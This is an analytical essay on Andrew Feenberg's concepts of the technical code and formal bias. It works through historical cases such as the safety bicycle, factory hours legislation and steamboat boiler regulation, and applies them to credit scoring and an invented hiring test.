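# Andrew Feenberg's technical code and formal bias, and their use in the study of algorithms

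## Why Feenberg denies that technology is neutral

Andrew Feenberg is an American philosopher of technology who taught at San Diego State University and later at Simon Fraser University. He trained in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who extended Marx's criticism of the economy to culture and reason. In *Critical Constructivism*, a late summary of his position, he still names the early Frankfurt School as his major influence. He set out his theory in *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), *Questioning Technology* (1999), *Transforming Technology* (2002, a revision of the 1991 book), and *Technosystem* (2017).

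Feenberg denies that technology is neutral because he holds that social values shape the design of machines and procedures, as well as how people use them. He bases two concepts on this claim. The technical code is the rule, often unwritten, by which people turn social demands into technical specifications. Formal bias is the unfairness that arises when people apply one neutral-looking standard in conditions that favour some groups over others.

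### Tool or destiny

Most people and most governments hold what Feenberg calls the instrumental theory, the view that technologies are tools that can serve any purpose their users have. In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg separates four claims that people tend to conflate when they call technology neutral.

- Tools are indifferent to ends. The same means can serve many purposes.
- They are indifferent to politics. A hammer or a steam turbine works under capitalism and under socialism, whereas a legal or religious institution is too entangled with its own society to move easily. Only cost seems to limit the transfer of a technology.
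- They are rational. They rest on causal truths that hold in every society, so what works in one should work in another.
- One norm, efficiency, applies to them everywhere. Economists compare the productivity of labour across countries and centuries on a single scale.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Feenberg accepts that the physics of a steam turbine is the same in Moscow and in Chicago. But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, and somebody has to decide what counts as either. His later arguments mostly concern this point.

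If efficiency does have a single meaning, pursuing any other value means giving up some efficiency. In his 1991 book, Feenberg gives "You cannot optimize two variables" as the fundamental law of the instrumental theory, under which cleaner air, for example, requires a loss of efficiency. He adds the case of someone who thinks contraception is neutral in itself but renounces it out of respect for the sacredness of life. On this view, values can restrict the use of technology but cannot change the technology itself.

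A minority denies that technology is neutral at all. Feenberg calls their view the substantive theory and associates it with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who wrote that technique had become autonomous, and with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who thought modern technology turns the whole world, people included, into raw material. Feenberg illustrates the view with fast food. An instrumentalist will point out that a well-prepared burger supplies the same calories as a family dinner with less trouble. Feenberg replies that treating a meal as a way to deliver calories is already a choice of values, and that people who adopt the technology make such choices without noticing.

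Feenberg thinks both theories of technology lead to the same attitude, "take it or leave it". If technology is a neutral tool, as the instrumental theory holds, people can make political decisions about how widely to use it but not about its design. If technology is a culture of domination, people can follow it to the end or retreat to a simpler life. This is a little unfair to the instrumental theory. Someone who regards technologies as tools can still think a tool is badly designed and ask for a better one. His criticism holds only if "better" means "more efficient" and nobody disputes what efficiency is. Heidegger also offered an alternative to surrender and retreat, which he called a free relation to technology. Feenberg replies in the essay *Democratic Rationalization* that this changes people's attitude but leaves the devices as they were.

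Japan before the Second World War and the Soviet Union both imported Western technology on a vast scale to serve their own values, yet in Feenberg's telling both came out looking much like the West. This convergence seems at first to favour the substantive theory and to count against the claim that technology is open to choice. In *Critical Constructivism* Feenberg answers that Soviet planners took over machines and management methods that capitalist firms had developed to control their workers, and so took over the control as well. This answer works only if the equipment itself embodies control.

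### Weber, Marcuse and the control of workers

The German sociologist Max Weber called the growing role of calculation, rules and control in social life "rationalization", and he expected it to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. He saw that capitalists and officials rise to the top of a rationalized society. Yet he regarded calculating reason as free of values, because it concerns the efficiency of means and not the choice of ends. Feenberg finds it puzzling that the spread of a neutral method would keep concentrating power in a few hands.

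Marcuse, the member of the Frankfurt School on whom Feenberg draws most, discussed Weber's theory in an essay published in German in 1964. As Feenberg reconstructs the argument, Weber conflates the control of nature by technology with the control of workers by management. Every society seeks some control over nature, but management arises under a particular arrangement, the wage system, in which a worker's pay has no essential link to the firm's income. Such a worker lacks the immediate interest in output that a farmer or craftsman once had, so someone has to make sure the work gets done. Overseers did this at first, and owners later built part of the overseer's job into the machinery.

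Feenberg's example is the assembly line, which sets the pace of work, breaks skilled jobs into unskilled ones, and raises productivity by tightening discipline. He argues that in an economy of workers' cooperatives, where people disciplined themselves, nobody would see the line as an advance. This conjecture is contestable, because a moving line also saves time by bringing the parts to the worker, and a cooperative might want that saving. The safer conclusion is that some of the line's advantage comes from discipline, and that this part is worth less where workers have no reason to resist.

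### The bicycle

Marcuse's argument also depends on underdetermination, the premise that technical criteria alone usually leave several workable designs to choose from. If physics and cost left only one workable way to build cars, the owners' interest in discipline would explain nothing about the design of the factory. Feenberg takes this premise from the sociology of technology, especially Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Sociologists of science had begun to explain accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of social cause, without first asking which were true. Pinch and Bijker proposed to study technologies the same way, which rules out explaining a design's success simply by the fact that it worked.

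Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. On the high-wheeled "Ordinary" of the 1870s, the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so one turn carried the rider about 4.7 metres on a wheel 1.5 metres across, but only 2.2 metres on a wheel of 0.7 metres. Large wheels were therefore fast, but they were also unstable. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, an overview of the method, lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups with a view of the machine. The athletes saw it as a sporting machine, while people who wanted transport saw it as a hazard and were better served by a bicycle with two low wheels. Pinch and Bijker call this openness to rival understandings "interpretative flexibility".

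According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its familiar form, with low wheels, rear chain drive, diamond frame and air tyres. Feenberg argues that the high-wheeler and the safety bicycle coexisted for years and that neither was a stage in the other's development, although the high-wheeler looks like a clumsy early stage in hindsight. He also points out that a problem can change while people are solving it. The air tyre is a good example. It addressed a worry about safety for women and elderly men, but racing cyclists adopted it because it turned out to be faster.

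A sceptic can reply that engineering settled the matter. Once a geared chain let a small wheel cover as much ground per turn of the pedals as a large one, racers had little reason to keep riding high-wheeled bicycles. That seems right, and it limits what the case proves. Technical criteria left two workable designs open for some years because riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for, but the case doesn't show that both would have stayed open indefinitely.

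### Child labour and the Factory Bill of 1844

Feenberg divides technological determinism into two theses. The first is that technical progress follows a single track of necessary stages, and the example of the bicycle counts against it. The second is that social institutions must adapt to the requirements of the technology they depend on. He argues against the second with the struggle over factory labour in nineteenth-century England.

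In *Subversive Rationalization*, the earlier version of the same essay, Feenberg (1992) wrote that opponents of regulation claimed industrial production required child labor and a long working day. The later version quotes the debate on the Factory Bill of 1844, in which opponents called regulation a "false principle of humanity" that was certain to defeat itself.

The dispute was narrower than Feenberg suggests. Hansard's *Hours of labour in factories* records one day of that debate, in which the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, reminds the House of Commons that nobody is asking whether children should stop working in factories. The law already barred children under nine and limited those between nine and thirteen to eight hours a day. The government now proposed to cut that limit to six and a half hours, and Graham reported that the manufacturers consented. The dispute was over an amendment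 by Lord Ashley, the chief advocate of regulation, to cut the working day of older children and women from twelve hours to ten.

The opponents answered with specific predictions. Graham argued that competition made machinery obsolete within twelve or thirteen years, so an owner who lost a sixth of its running time could never recover the outlay with interest. He cited a factory inspector's estimate that wages would fall by 13 per cent with an eleven-hour day and by 25 per cent with a ten-hour day. Another member, Milner Gibson, read out a calculation by the economist Nassau Senior, who imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, producing goods worth £115,000 a year in a day of twenty-three half-hours. Each half-hour accounts for £5,000. Twenty of them replace the capital, one pays for wear and tear, and the last two yield the entire net profit of £10,000, so shortening the day by an hour would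 eliminate the profit.

Senior's calculation holds cotton use and machine speed fixed, but a mill that runs for fewer hours uses less cotton, and its owner can run the machines faster. Graham, the minister leading the resistance to shorter hours, told the House he had no doubt that the earlier Factory Act had stimulated the improvement of machinery "in the highest degree", and that if Parliament cut hours again the owners would speed up the machines to make up for the loss. His view is very close to Feenberg's thesis.

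Parliament enacted the ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847, and the cotton industry kept growing. In Feenberg's account, factory work then became more intense, in a way that no longer suited the old conditions. Society came to see children as learners and consumers. They started work at an older age, with more skill and discipline, which designers began to take for granted. Technology had adapted to a social demand, contrary to determinism, which predicts that the demand must give way.

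One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, so the argument succeeds to that extent, but it is weaker beyond that. The opponents mostly forecast expense rather than technical impossibility, and they were partly right. Graham warned that faster machines would make the work "more intense and severe", and Feenberg agrees that it intensified. The causes are also hard to separate. Children went on working half-time in textile mills into the twentieth century, which left decades in which rising wages, compulsory schooling and new machinery could have produced some of the change that Feenberg credits to regulation.

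Feenberg grants that new demands impose visible costs at first, but says that better designs can usually be found. One case, chosen because it succeeded, cannot show that this is usually true. The case also does not support his boldest claim, that technology is "just another dependent social variable". The evidence better fits his more careful claim that technical and social factors both shape development.

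### The parts of an algorithmic system

Feenberg and later writers have applied these ideas to algorithmic systems, meaning computer procedures that score, rank or sort people or content, together with the settings in which people use them. Many such systems contain a learned model, a formula that a computer fits to past examples. A bank, for example, might want such a model to help it decide on loans.

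Managers and data specialists first choose a target, the quantity the model will predict. A bank wants good customers, but its records have no column for that, so the team might choose to predict whether a borrower misses three payments within a year. They could instead have chosen profit per borrower, which would rank people differently, since someone who often pays late and is charged fees may be quite profitable.

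The training data consist of what the bank knew about each past borrower and what happened to the loan. The team decides which years and which facts to include. It has less control over who appears in the records, because earlier loan officers decided that. The people they refused have no repayment history for the model to learn from.

The finished model gives each new applicant a score, say a 7 per cent risk of default. To decide whom to refuse, the bank also needs a cut-off. If it earns £300 on a repaid loan and loses £2,700 on a default, lending is profitable on average whenever the risk is below 10 per cent. Suppose the bank also counts £200 of harm to each reliable applicant it wrongly turns away. The cut-off then rises to about 16 per cent. Managers usually set this number, and they can change it without changing the model.

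## The technical code: how social values become specifications

When several designs meet the technical criteria, the technical code determines which one people build. Feenberg describes four steps by which a social demand becomes a specification, and illustrates them with the household refrigerator.

### From parts to standards

Engineers start from technical elements, which are basic principles or components such as the spring, the lever or the electric circuit. In *The Bias of Technology*, a chapter of *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg calls these elements "relatively" neutral, mainly meaning that they favour neither rulers nor ruled. He compares them to the words of a language, which speakers can combine into sentences with very different meanings. A refrigerator combines circuits, a motor, insulation and a special gas, but the physics of these parts does not determine how big it should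 be.

The second step is selection. As Feenberg explains in *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, manufacturers size refrigerators to suit a standard family, but family size alone does not determine the size they choose. Refrigerators tend to be smaller where people walk to the shops every day than where they drive there once a week. A refrigerator's capacity in cubic feet therefore depends partly on how a society arranges its households and streets. The refrigerator must also work, but Feenberg argues that explaining a design by the fact that it works is like explaining why someone spoke a particular sentence by pointing out that it was grammatical.

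Next, the choice becomes a standard. Officials write some standards into regulations, while engineers pick up others in training without seeing them stated. Finally, the standard comes to look like a technical necessity, because later engineers take it as their starting point. Feenberg describes the code as "cast in iron". He also writes of a "technological unconscious", because people forget the protests behind many environmental standards once the standards become routine.

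These steps are a way of analysing a design, and they need not happen in this order. Loggers who fell a tree and strip its bark, for example, are already working to the board sizes that builders and building law require. Feenberg used to call the stripping-down of natural things into useful parts "primary instrumentalization", and the fitting of those parts to a social world "secondary instrumentalization". Many readers took "primary" to mean "first in time", so in *Technosystem* he changed the terms to "causal" and "cultural functionalization".

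An unwritten code also raises a problem of evidence. If a sociologist infers the code from the machines and then uses it to explain them, the explanation is circular. Feenberg treats any statement of a code as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model of the continuing translation between experts and everyone else. Records of that translation could therefore help avoid the circularity. For example, when it became clear that the refrigerant gas was destroying the ozone layer, environmentalists voiced the public's fear of skin cancer, governments wrote regulations, and engineers changed their procedures. The evidence on refrigerator size is weaker. Feenberg offers only a correlation with shopping habits, and the size could be influencing the habits, since a household with a large refrigerator can put off shopping for a week.

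### Managers' freedom and clean air

Feenberg has defined the technical code in two ways. In *Transforming Technology* he discusses the technical code of capitalism, which he ties to operational autonomy, the freedom of managers to make technical decisions without answering to those affected by them. Managers with this freedom can reorganise production without regard to custom, workers' preferences or the effects on workers' households. Feenberg argues that managers have to preserve this freedom whatever else they want, so preserving it gradually becomes part of standard practice. On this definition, the code is the rule by which managers choose designs that leave them free to make similar choices in future.

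His main example is again the assembly line, which protects the managers' position as well as enforcing discipline. Workers who perform simple, repetitive tasks are easy to replace, and they lose the knowledge they would need to dispute how the work is run. Managers then meet less resistance when they choose the next generation of machines. They call the design efficient, and it is efficient by their own measure, so none of this requires a conspiracy.

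Feenberg has since considered the objection that newer factories no longer rely mainly on deskilling. He replies that his argument concerns a long pattern of development that centralises power, not any particular machine. With this reply, the claim survives the objection but becomes harder to test, because someone would have to find cases in which managers rejected an equally profitable design that shared control. Feenberg points to the historian David Noble's study of numerical control, the use of coded instructions to run machine tools. Noble argued that managers preferred it to a workable rival that relied on machinists' skill, partly because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. Evidence of this kind supports Feenberg's claim much better than the mere existence of assembly lines does.

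The second definition, from the interview *Questioning Algorithms* (Feenberg, 2022), is wider. Feenberg describes design as the translation of social demands into specifications, and the technical code as the general principles of that translation. His example is the demand for clean air, which engineers translated into the catalytic converter, a device that treats a car's exhaust. Deskilling remains one code among others, though it governs a whole range of technologies. He likens it to an algorithm written into economic culture instead of a computer.

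Feenberg used the term in this wider sense before the interview, in his 1992 essay, which applied it to safety rules for steamboat boilers. But a note in the same essay describes the code as the "standpoint" of the dominant social groups, which does not fit well with rules that legislators imposed on boat owners.

The wider definition covers such rules. A clean-air law takes a decision away from car makers and so reduces their operational autonomy, which makes it an exception to the code in the narrow sense but an ordinary example of one in the wide sense. The wide definition also lets Feenberg speak of replacing a bad code with a better one. However, it is less useful for prediction. The narrow definition implies that managers will tend to reject an equally profitable design that gives workers more say, which can be tested, while the wide one implies nothing until someone specifies whose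 demand prevailed and why. The wide definition is also less useful for criticism, since every product has a code in this sense and finding one is no objection to the product. It is probably best to treat the narrow code as a special case of the wide one, and to ask each time whose demand prevailed.

A translation can also leave out part of the demand. The converter, for example, removes some pollutants from each car's exhaust but does not reduce the number of cars.

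### The bursting boilers

Steamboat boilers were the first technology the US government regulated for safety. According to Feenberg, explosions killed or injured over 5,000 people between 1816, when someone first proposed regulation, and 1852, when it took effect. Passengers kept travelling by steamboat in growing numbers, which owners took as a sign of confidence. Owners also complained about the cost of safer designs, while politicians found they could win votes by demanding safety. Once Congress required improvements, the accident rate fell dramatically. Feenberg concludes that boiler design depended on a judgment about safety, and that the technical results would differ depending on whether that judgment was left to the market or made politically.

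His source was the historian John Burke, and the dates need correcting. The first deadly explosion was in 1816, aboard the *Washington* on the Ohio River, according to *Invention & Technology*'s *The Future Of An Explosion*. Proposals for regulation followed in 1817, when a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended boiler tests and a locked safety valve. The state legislature ignored the recommendations.

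Effective boiler regulation began in 1852, but Congress first regulated boilers in 1838, after an explosion aboard the *Moselle* at Cincinnati killed well over a hundred people. The 1838 law required inspections but gave no criteria for them, and the boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars a boiler. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) reports only eighteen prosecutions under the law's manslaughter section in ten years, and at least 70 explosions with more than 600 deaths between 1841 and 1848.

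The casualty figure is plausible. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate of some 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848, and the casualty figure also includes the injured and the four years after 1848.

The 1852 act turned the demand for safety into numerical limits and required parts. Inspectors had to test boilers every year with water at one and a half times their working pressure, and the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The act also required an adequate supply of water to the boiler, iron plate stamped according to quality, and a safety valve in a locked case, because engineers sometimes tampered with valves to gain speed. *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, a compilation of federal law, has separate sections on steam pressure, the thickness of boiler plate and safety valves.

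The owners were less united than Feenberg suggests, and the code was a compromise that they helped to write. Langlois and colleagues report that owners on the east coast tended to oppose legislation, while those on the western rivers wanted the government to take over the cost of inspection. Owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed, and persuaded Congress to drop a rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence.

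Langlois and colleagues measured boiler safety by dividing the number of explosions on the western rivers by the estimated distance that passengers and crew travelled. They found no measurable effect from the law of 1838. After the 1852 law the rate dropped sharply, and their main estimate implies about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the other factors in their model would predict. But boilers had been getting safer for decades. The rate fell from about 80 explosions per billion person-miles in 1825 to about 10 in 1850. Projecting that trend forward, they estimate that without the 1852 law the rate would have been 9.5 in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was 2.2 in both years. This suggests that the law brought forward much of an improvement that was already under way. The projection is rough, since it rests on reconstructed traffic figures and assumes that nothing else changed in 1852.

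Feenberg argues that Congress would hardly have needed to legislate if technical progress alone determined boiler design. He is right that there was a choice of designs. Western boats used crude high-pressure engines, which suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skilled labour, while low-pressure boilers were more typical in the east. But he leaves out the improvements that mechanics made without being required to by law. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. From 1831 to 1836 a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, paid by the Treasury, blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories of why boilers burst. Funding this research was also a political decision, so the gains in safety can't be credited entirely to the market.

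### Is safety a cost?

An economist can accept all of this history and still object that safety costs money. Owners pay for thick plate, extra valves and yearly tests, then recover the money through fares. On this view, society gives up some cheap transport for safety, just as it gives up some output for fairness to workers or customers.

Feenberg replies that this describes a standard only while people are still arguing about it. Once settled, a higher standard changes the definition of the product. After a boiler code is settled, nobody lists the thickness of the wall as the "price" of safety, and an owner who makes the wall thinner to save money is committing a crime. Later improvements build on the new standard, and soon nobody misses the cheap, dangerous boilers.

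This fairly describes how most firms treat an established rule, although some people still make the trade-off illegally. In 1865, thirteen years after the act, the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, killing 1,800 by some estimates. Voulgaris writes in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* that the boat had a legal capacity of 376, and that the man who repaired its damaged boiler testified that the captain was in too much of a hurry for a proper job.

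The reply is weaker as an argument about costs, because Feenberg explains why people stop noticing a cost but doesn't show that it has gone. Suppose stronger plate adds $200 to the price of every boiler. Once the law requires it of everyone, no owner loses business to a cheaper rival and people stop discussing the $200, but passengers still pay it.

Feenberg's better argument concerns the baseline. An owner who calls the $200 the price of safety is comparing the safe boiler with a cheap one whose other costs fell on scalded passengers and their families. If those costs are counted, the safe boiler may be cheaper overall. Feenberg makes this point about pollution, saying that a cleaner process can raise efficiency "in broad terms" by avoiding harmful and costly side effects.

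He also argues that good engineering can remove a trade-off by meeting several demands with one mechanism. Following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he calls this "concretization", and his example is the electric car, which serves both commuters and environmentalists. Another example comes from steamboats, whose crews kept up steam at each stop to save time. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat, so the water could fall dangerously low. The "doctor pump", which came into wide use just before the act of 1852, made fast stops safer because it kept feeding the boiler at the dock. But a yearly inspection has no such double benefit, and whether a design can provide one has to be found out case by case.

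As with factory hours, Feenberg grants that moving to a new standard has real costs. He allows economists' calculations some role during the transition, though he distrusts their estimates of what an asthma attack or a day's trout fishing is worth. He adds that someone who foresees the new code "can often ignore contemporary arguments that will soon be silenced".

The boilers show why this is risky advice. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used a metal alloy with a low melting point to warn of dangerous heat in a boiler. The Treasury Department promoted it after the 1852 act and by 1855 had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. Officials saw it as insurance against careless engineers. The engineers called it "humbug" and thought it robbed them of control over their own machinery. It apparently did not work well, and by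 the early 1860s their resistance had put an end to it. In 1855 an official could easily have dismissed their complaints as objections that would soon end under the new code. The pressure test became part of a proper boiler and the safety guard did not, which nobody could have predicted from the demand for safety alone. Like the assembly line, the guard was meant to take a decision out of workers' hands, though its purpose was to protect the public.

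A deeper difficulty is that Feenberg's own theory interprets the absence of controversy inconsistently. When he defends regulation, he treats the end of controversy as a sign that a standard has become part of the product. When he criticises the assembly line, he treats the same lack of controversy as an illusion of necessity that hides a choice. It cannot count in favour of one code and against the other, because a settled standard may be a good one, or the people it harms may have lost the argument. This matters especially for fairness, because a fairer rule may take from one group what it gives to another, whereas nearly everyone gains from a boiler that doesn't explode, including the owner who would otherwise lose the boat.

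### How users change a code

The difference between the two cases might be whether the people affected had any chance to object. Feenberg observes that the public nearly always intervenes after a technology is in use. People describe a harm in everyday language, and experts who take up the complaint turn it into a specification. His example is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed the colour and smell of their water and a scientist who tested it identified lead. A chemist sees lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains, but ideas such as "health" let the two sides talk about the same thing.

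Feenberg's two favourite cases of such change are the French Minitel and AIDS drug trials. The Minitel was a small terminal that the French telephone company designed to give subscribers access to databases. The company feared that people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Because of this, some users thought they should be able to talk to one another on the network. Many came to use it mainly for anonymous chat, in search of amusement, company or sex, which turned an information service into a medium of conversation.

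The case clearly shows that users can change what a technology is for, but it is less clear that they changed its technical code. The code changed only if engineers began to treat chat as a design requirement, and Feenberg says more about the new use than about any new specification.

The AIDS case is stronger because patients changed the rules of clinical trials. Doctors had restricted access to experimental drugs out of a paternalistic concern for patients' welfare. But for people with an incurable disease, a trial was also a form of care, perhaps the only one available, and they found the design of the early trials inhumanly restrictive. Many belonged to networks that the gay rights movement had already organised, so they could act together. Feenberg writes that researchers could not get consistent cooperation under the existing protocols, and that patients eventually forced changes in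 the design of the experiments.

Such changes can also make it harder to learn whether a drug works, because researchers may struggle to recruit a comparison group if patients can get the drug outside a trial. The patients in this case had influence because they were already organised and the researchers could not run a trial without them.

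## Formal bias: how an even-handed system can favour one group

People disadvantaged by an established standard often struggle to say what is wrong with it, because it treats everyone alike. Feenberg developed the concept of formal bias for such cases.

In *The Bias of Technology*, Feenberg starts from the ordinary idea that fairness means applying the same standard to everyone, whatever one's personal feelings. An employer who gives a job to a nephew, or who refuses to hire women, departs from the standard that jobs should go to the best-qualified applicant. Feenberg calls this substantive bias. Formal bias arises when people apply the same standard to everyone, but those they apply it to are not comparable or the conditions "favor some at the expense of others". For example, a court may allow both sides in a dispute to hire any lawyer they like when only one side can afford a good one.

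Critics need different evidence to expose each kind of bias. People who discriminate usually cite supposed facts, such as that women are bad at the work, rather than admit to a mere preference, and a critic can show that these claims are false. With formal bias, the facts are usually correct. The judge followed the rules and the trial record is accurate, so a critic has to bring in facts that the court treated as irrelevant, such as the price of a lawyer and the incomes of the two sides. Feenberg keeps the distinction in his 2017 book and, according to the review *Andrew Feenberg, Technosystem*, holds that uncovering formal bias takes "historical and contextual analysis".

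Another of Feenberg's examples is a computer that grades a culturally biased test. The computer gives the same mark for the same answer, whoever wrote it, so an audit of the marking would find no mistakes. The bias comes from choosing those questions and setting them for people who grew up in different cultures. He calls neutrality the "essential precondition" of this kind of bias. If the computer took marks off one group, the bias would be substantive and much easier to spot.

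### Marx on equal exchange

Feenberg takes the terms "formal" and "substantive" from Weber's theory of rationality, but the idea of formal bias comes from Marx's account of wages. In *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, Feenberg explains that Marx assumed people in a market exchange things of equal value, and asked how such a market could produce so much inequality. Many socialists of his time instead agreed with the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon that "property is theft".

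Economists of the period measured the value of a thing by the labour needed to produce it. By that measure, the value of the labour an employer buys is the labour needed to keep the worker fed, housed and fit for work. Suppose a worker's daily needs take five hours of labour to produce. An employer who pays a wage worth five hours has paid the full price. But if the working day lasts ten hours, the employer also gets the product of the other five without cheating anyone.

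The rule of equal exchange does not determine the length of the working day. Employers set it, but a society could set it differently, as Parliament did when it enacted the ten-hour day. Feenberg therefore compares the length of the working day to an underdetermined feature of a machine, which powerful people settle in their own favour.

Feenberg calls the content of Marx's theory "questionable" and values it mainly for its form, which shows that a rational system can produce a biased outcome. Few economists now accept that labour determines value. Without that premise, the example no longer explains why the outcome is unfair, so a critic needs another reason. One possible reason is that a worker without savings has to take a job this week, whereas the employer can usually wait, so the same freedom to bargain is worth more to the employer.

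Feenberg's modern example is redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages or insurance to people in certain neighbourhoods, typically ones where minorities live. In *The Mediation is the Message*, Feenberg (2013) describes it as a translation of racial inequality into the technical specifications of the mortgage market. The example is less clear than he suggests, because some redlining used race itself as a criterion. In the 1930s, federal appraisers in the United States marked neighbourhoods down partly because of the race of the residents. Feenberg writes that unprejudiced people can apply classifications based on race or gender "in all innocence", with highly prejudicial results. But a rule that mentions race sets different standards for different people, and in his 2002 text he counts that as substantive bias even when the clerk who follows the rule has no prejudice. Redlining is a clear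 case of formal bias only when lenders apply some other criterion everywhere, such as a neighbourhood's record of defaults. Earlier refusals of credit may then have helped to cause a bad record.

### Does the bias have to serve domination?

Feenberg's definitions of formal bias vary in strictness. In 2002 he wrote that its essence is the prejudicial choice of the "time, place, and manner" of introducing a system made of relatively neutral elements. He added that a critic must show that the outcome "is no accident but reproduces a relationship of domination". By "no accident" he probably means that the outcome fits an existing pattern of power and helps to maintain it. He can't mean that somebody planned it, because the same passage says that formal bias need not involve any feeling of prejudice. On this reading, a critic would need evidence that one group already has power over another and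 that the system helps to maintain that power.

*The Rational Critique of Rationality* drops this requirement and requires only that people have structured a system "in such a way as to favor a particular social group". The examples in the 2013 paper fit this looser definition. Most tools suit right-handed people, which Feenberg counts as a bias in design that involves no prejudice. It involves no domination either, since right-handed people do not rule over left-handed ones. He also describes a bias that comes from the context of use. An accurate map of a coast helped European navigators conquer it, while the inhabitants already knew their way around and did not need one.

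The looser definition covers more cases but is less useful for criticism, because almost every standard favours somebody. An eyesight test for drivers favours people with good eyes, but few people would call it unfair. Anyone who uses the looser definition therefore has to say which advantages are unfair. The 2002 definition largely removes this need because it covers only advantages that maintain domination, but it excludes people whom a badly designed system treats unfairly for no political reason.

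### A worked example

An invented hiring test illustrates the difference. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom are qualified for the job. The test has ten questions with four options each, and the pass mark is 8. Six questions cover skills needed for the job. Qualified applicants get all six right, and unqualified applicants get three. The other four require background knowledge that everyone in A has and nobody in B has, so applicants from B guess.

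Qualified applicants from A score 10 and pass, while unqualified ones score 7 and fail. A qualified applicant from B scores 6 on the skill questions and needs at least two lucky guesses out of four to pass. The chance of that is 1 − (3/4)⁴ − 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³ = 67/256, or about 26 per cent. So about 13 of B's 50 qualified applicants pass, compared with all 50 of A's. Unqualified applicants from B cannot pass, because even four lucky guesses bring their score only to 7.

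The test is unfair to B if fairness is measured by the share of qualified people who pass, which is 100 per cent in A and 26 per cent in B. It is fair if the measure is the share of those passing who are qualified, which is 100 per cent in both groups. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use both measures.

The employer will probably notice only the second measure. Everyone hired from either group does the job well, so the test looks perfect in the firm's records. To work out the first measure, someone would need to know how the rejected applicants would have done, and the firm has no records of that. This fits Feenberg's point that the facts usually support defenders of a formally biased system, as long as nobody looks beyond the system.

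Changing the pass mark does not solve the problem. With a pass mark of 6, every qualified applicant passes, but so does every unqualified applicant from A, because the background questions raise their scores to 7. Only half of the applicants who pass from A are qualified, compared with about 95 per cent of those from B. No single pass mark makes both measures equal unless everyone passes or everyone fails.

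The employer could drop the four background questions and set the pass mark at 6. All the qualified applicants would then pass, nobody else would, and everyone would face the same standard. Setting separate pass marks of 8 for A and 6 for B comes close to this result, but it applies different standards to different people, which is how Feenberg characterises substantive bias, even though the purpose here is to remove an unfairness. The original test was one of several workable designs, and a poor one even by the employer's own criterion, since it rejected 37 people who could have done the job.

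Now suppose that the four questions are about a popular film, and that A consists of its fans and B of everyone else. The numbers stay the same, and 37 qualified people still fail for a reason that has nothing to do with the job. But film fans do not dominate anyone, so the test has no formal bias under the 2002 definition. It does under the looser definition, provided that fans count as a social group. The looser definition seems right about the individual applicants, who have the same complaint in both versions. The 2002 definition, however, draws attention to how the harm adds up. With a single test about a film, some people miss out on one job. If employers everywhere set questions that suit the same powerful group, its members get most of the good jobs, which give them the chance to write later questions.

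In another variation, the test has only the six skill questions and a pass mark of 6, but worse schooling has left B with 20 qualified applicants instead of 50. Every qualified person passes and nobody else does, so both measures are 100 per cent in both groups, but 50 people from A pass and only 20 from B. A defender of the test can say that the schools did the damage and the test only detects it. Feenberg could reply that people leave out this kind of context when they judge a system in isolation. If B has bad schools because A controls the school budget, the test helps turn A's existing power into better jobs.

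The better answer depends on what the test is for. If officials use it to license electricians, passing unqualified people would endanger the public, and the remedy lies mainly with the schools. If a college uses it to fill places on a course that teaches those same six skills, the college gives the teaching to the people who need it least and widens the gap left by bad schooling. The questions and the marking are identical in both cases. Feenberg's phrase about time, place and manner is useful here, because the unfairness comes from the decision to use an accurate test to fill the course. Neither measure can detect this unfairness, since both take the number of qualified people as given.

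### Prejudiced designs

In *Technical politics*, a critical study of Feenberg's work, the sociologist Graeme Kirkpatrick (2020) argues that the theory makes too little room for designers who intend harm. On Kirkpatrick's reading, a technology has formal bias only if its designers had a neutral aim, such as efficiency, and it increases the operational autonomy of a privileged group. Feenberg also denies that prejudice has much place in engineering. In a 2010 book that Kirkpatrick quotes, Feenberg says that substantively biased technical decisions "lead to avoidable inefficiencies".

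Kirkpatrick's best counterexample is the "mosquito", a device that British property owners have used to drive teenagers away from shops and street corners. It gives off an unpleasant sound at a pitch adults cannot hear. Kirkpatrick argues that hostility to young people partly motivated the design, and that the device takes freedom from them without giving anyone else much benefit. He calls this loss "operational heteronomy", the reverse of operational autonomy. The mosquito also works as intended, which counts against the idea that prejudice leads to bad engineering.

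His other cases are less convincing. One comes from Cynthia Cockburn's history of the printing trade, in which unions and managers agreed to keep some machines unnecessarily heavy. Since the rules barred women from working with machinery above a certain weight, this reserved the better-paid jobs for men. But Kirkpatrick notes that, by Cockburn's account, the men wanted to protect their wages rather than to exclude women, so the motive may not have been prejudice. He also cites a tank shell that scatters four-centimetre metal darts. "Bias" seems the wrong word here, because the shell is cruel to anyone it hits.

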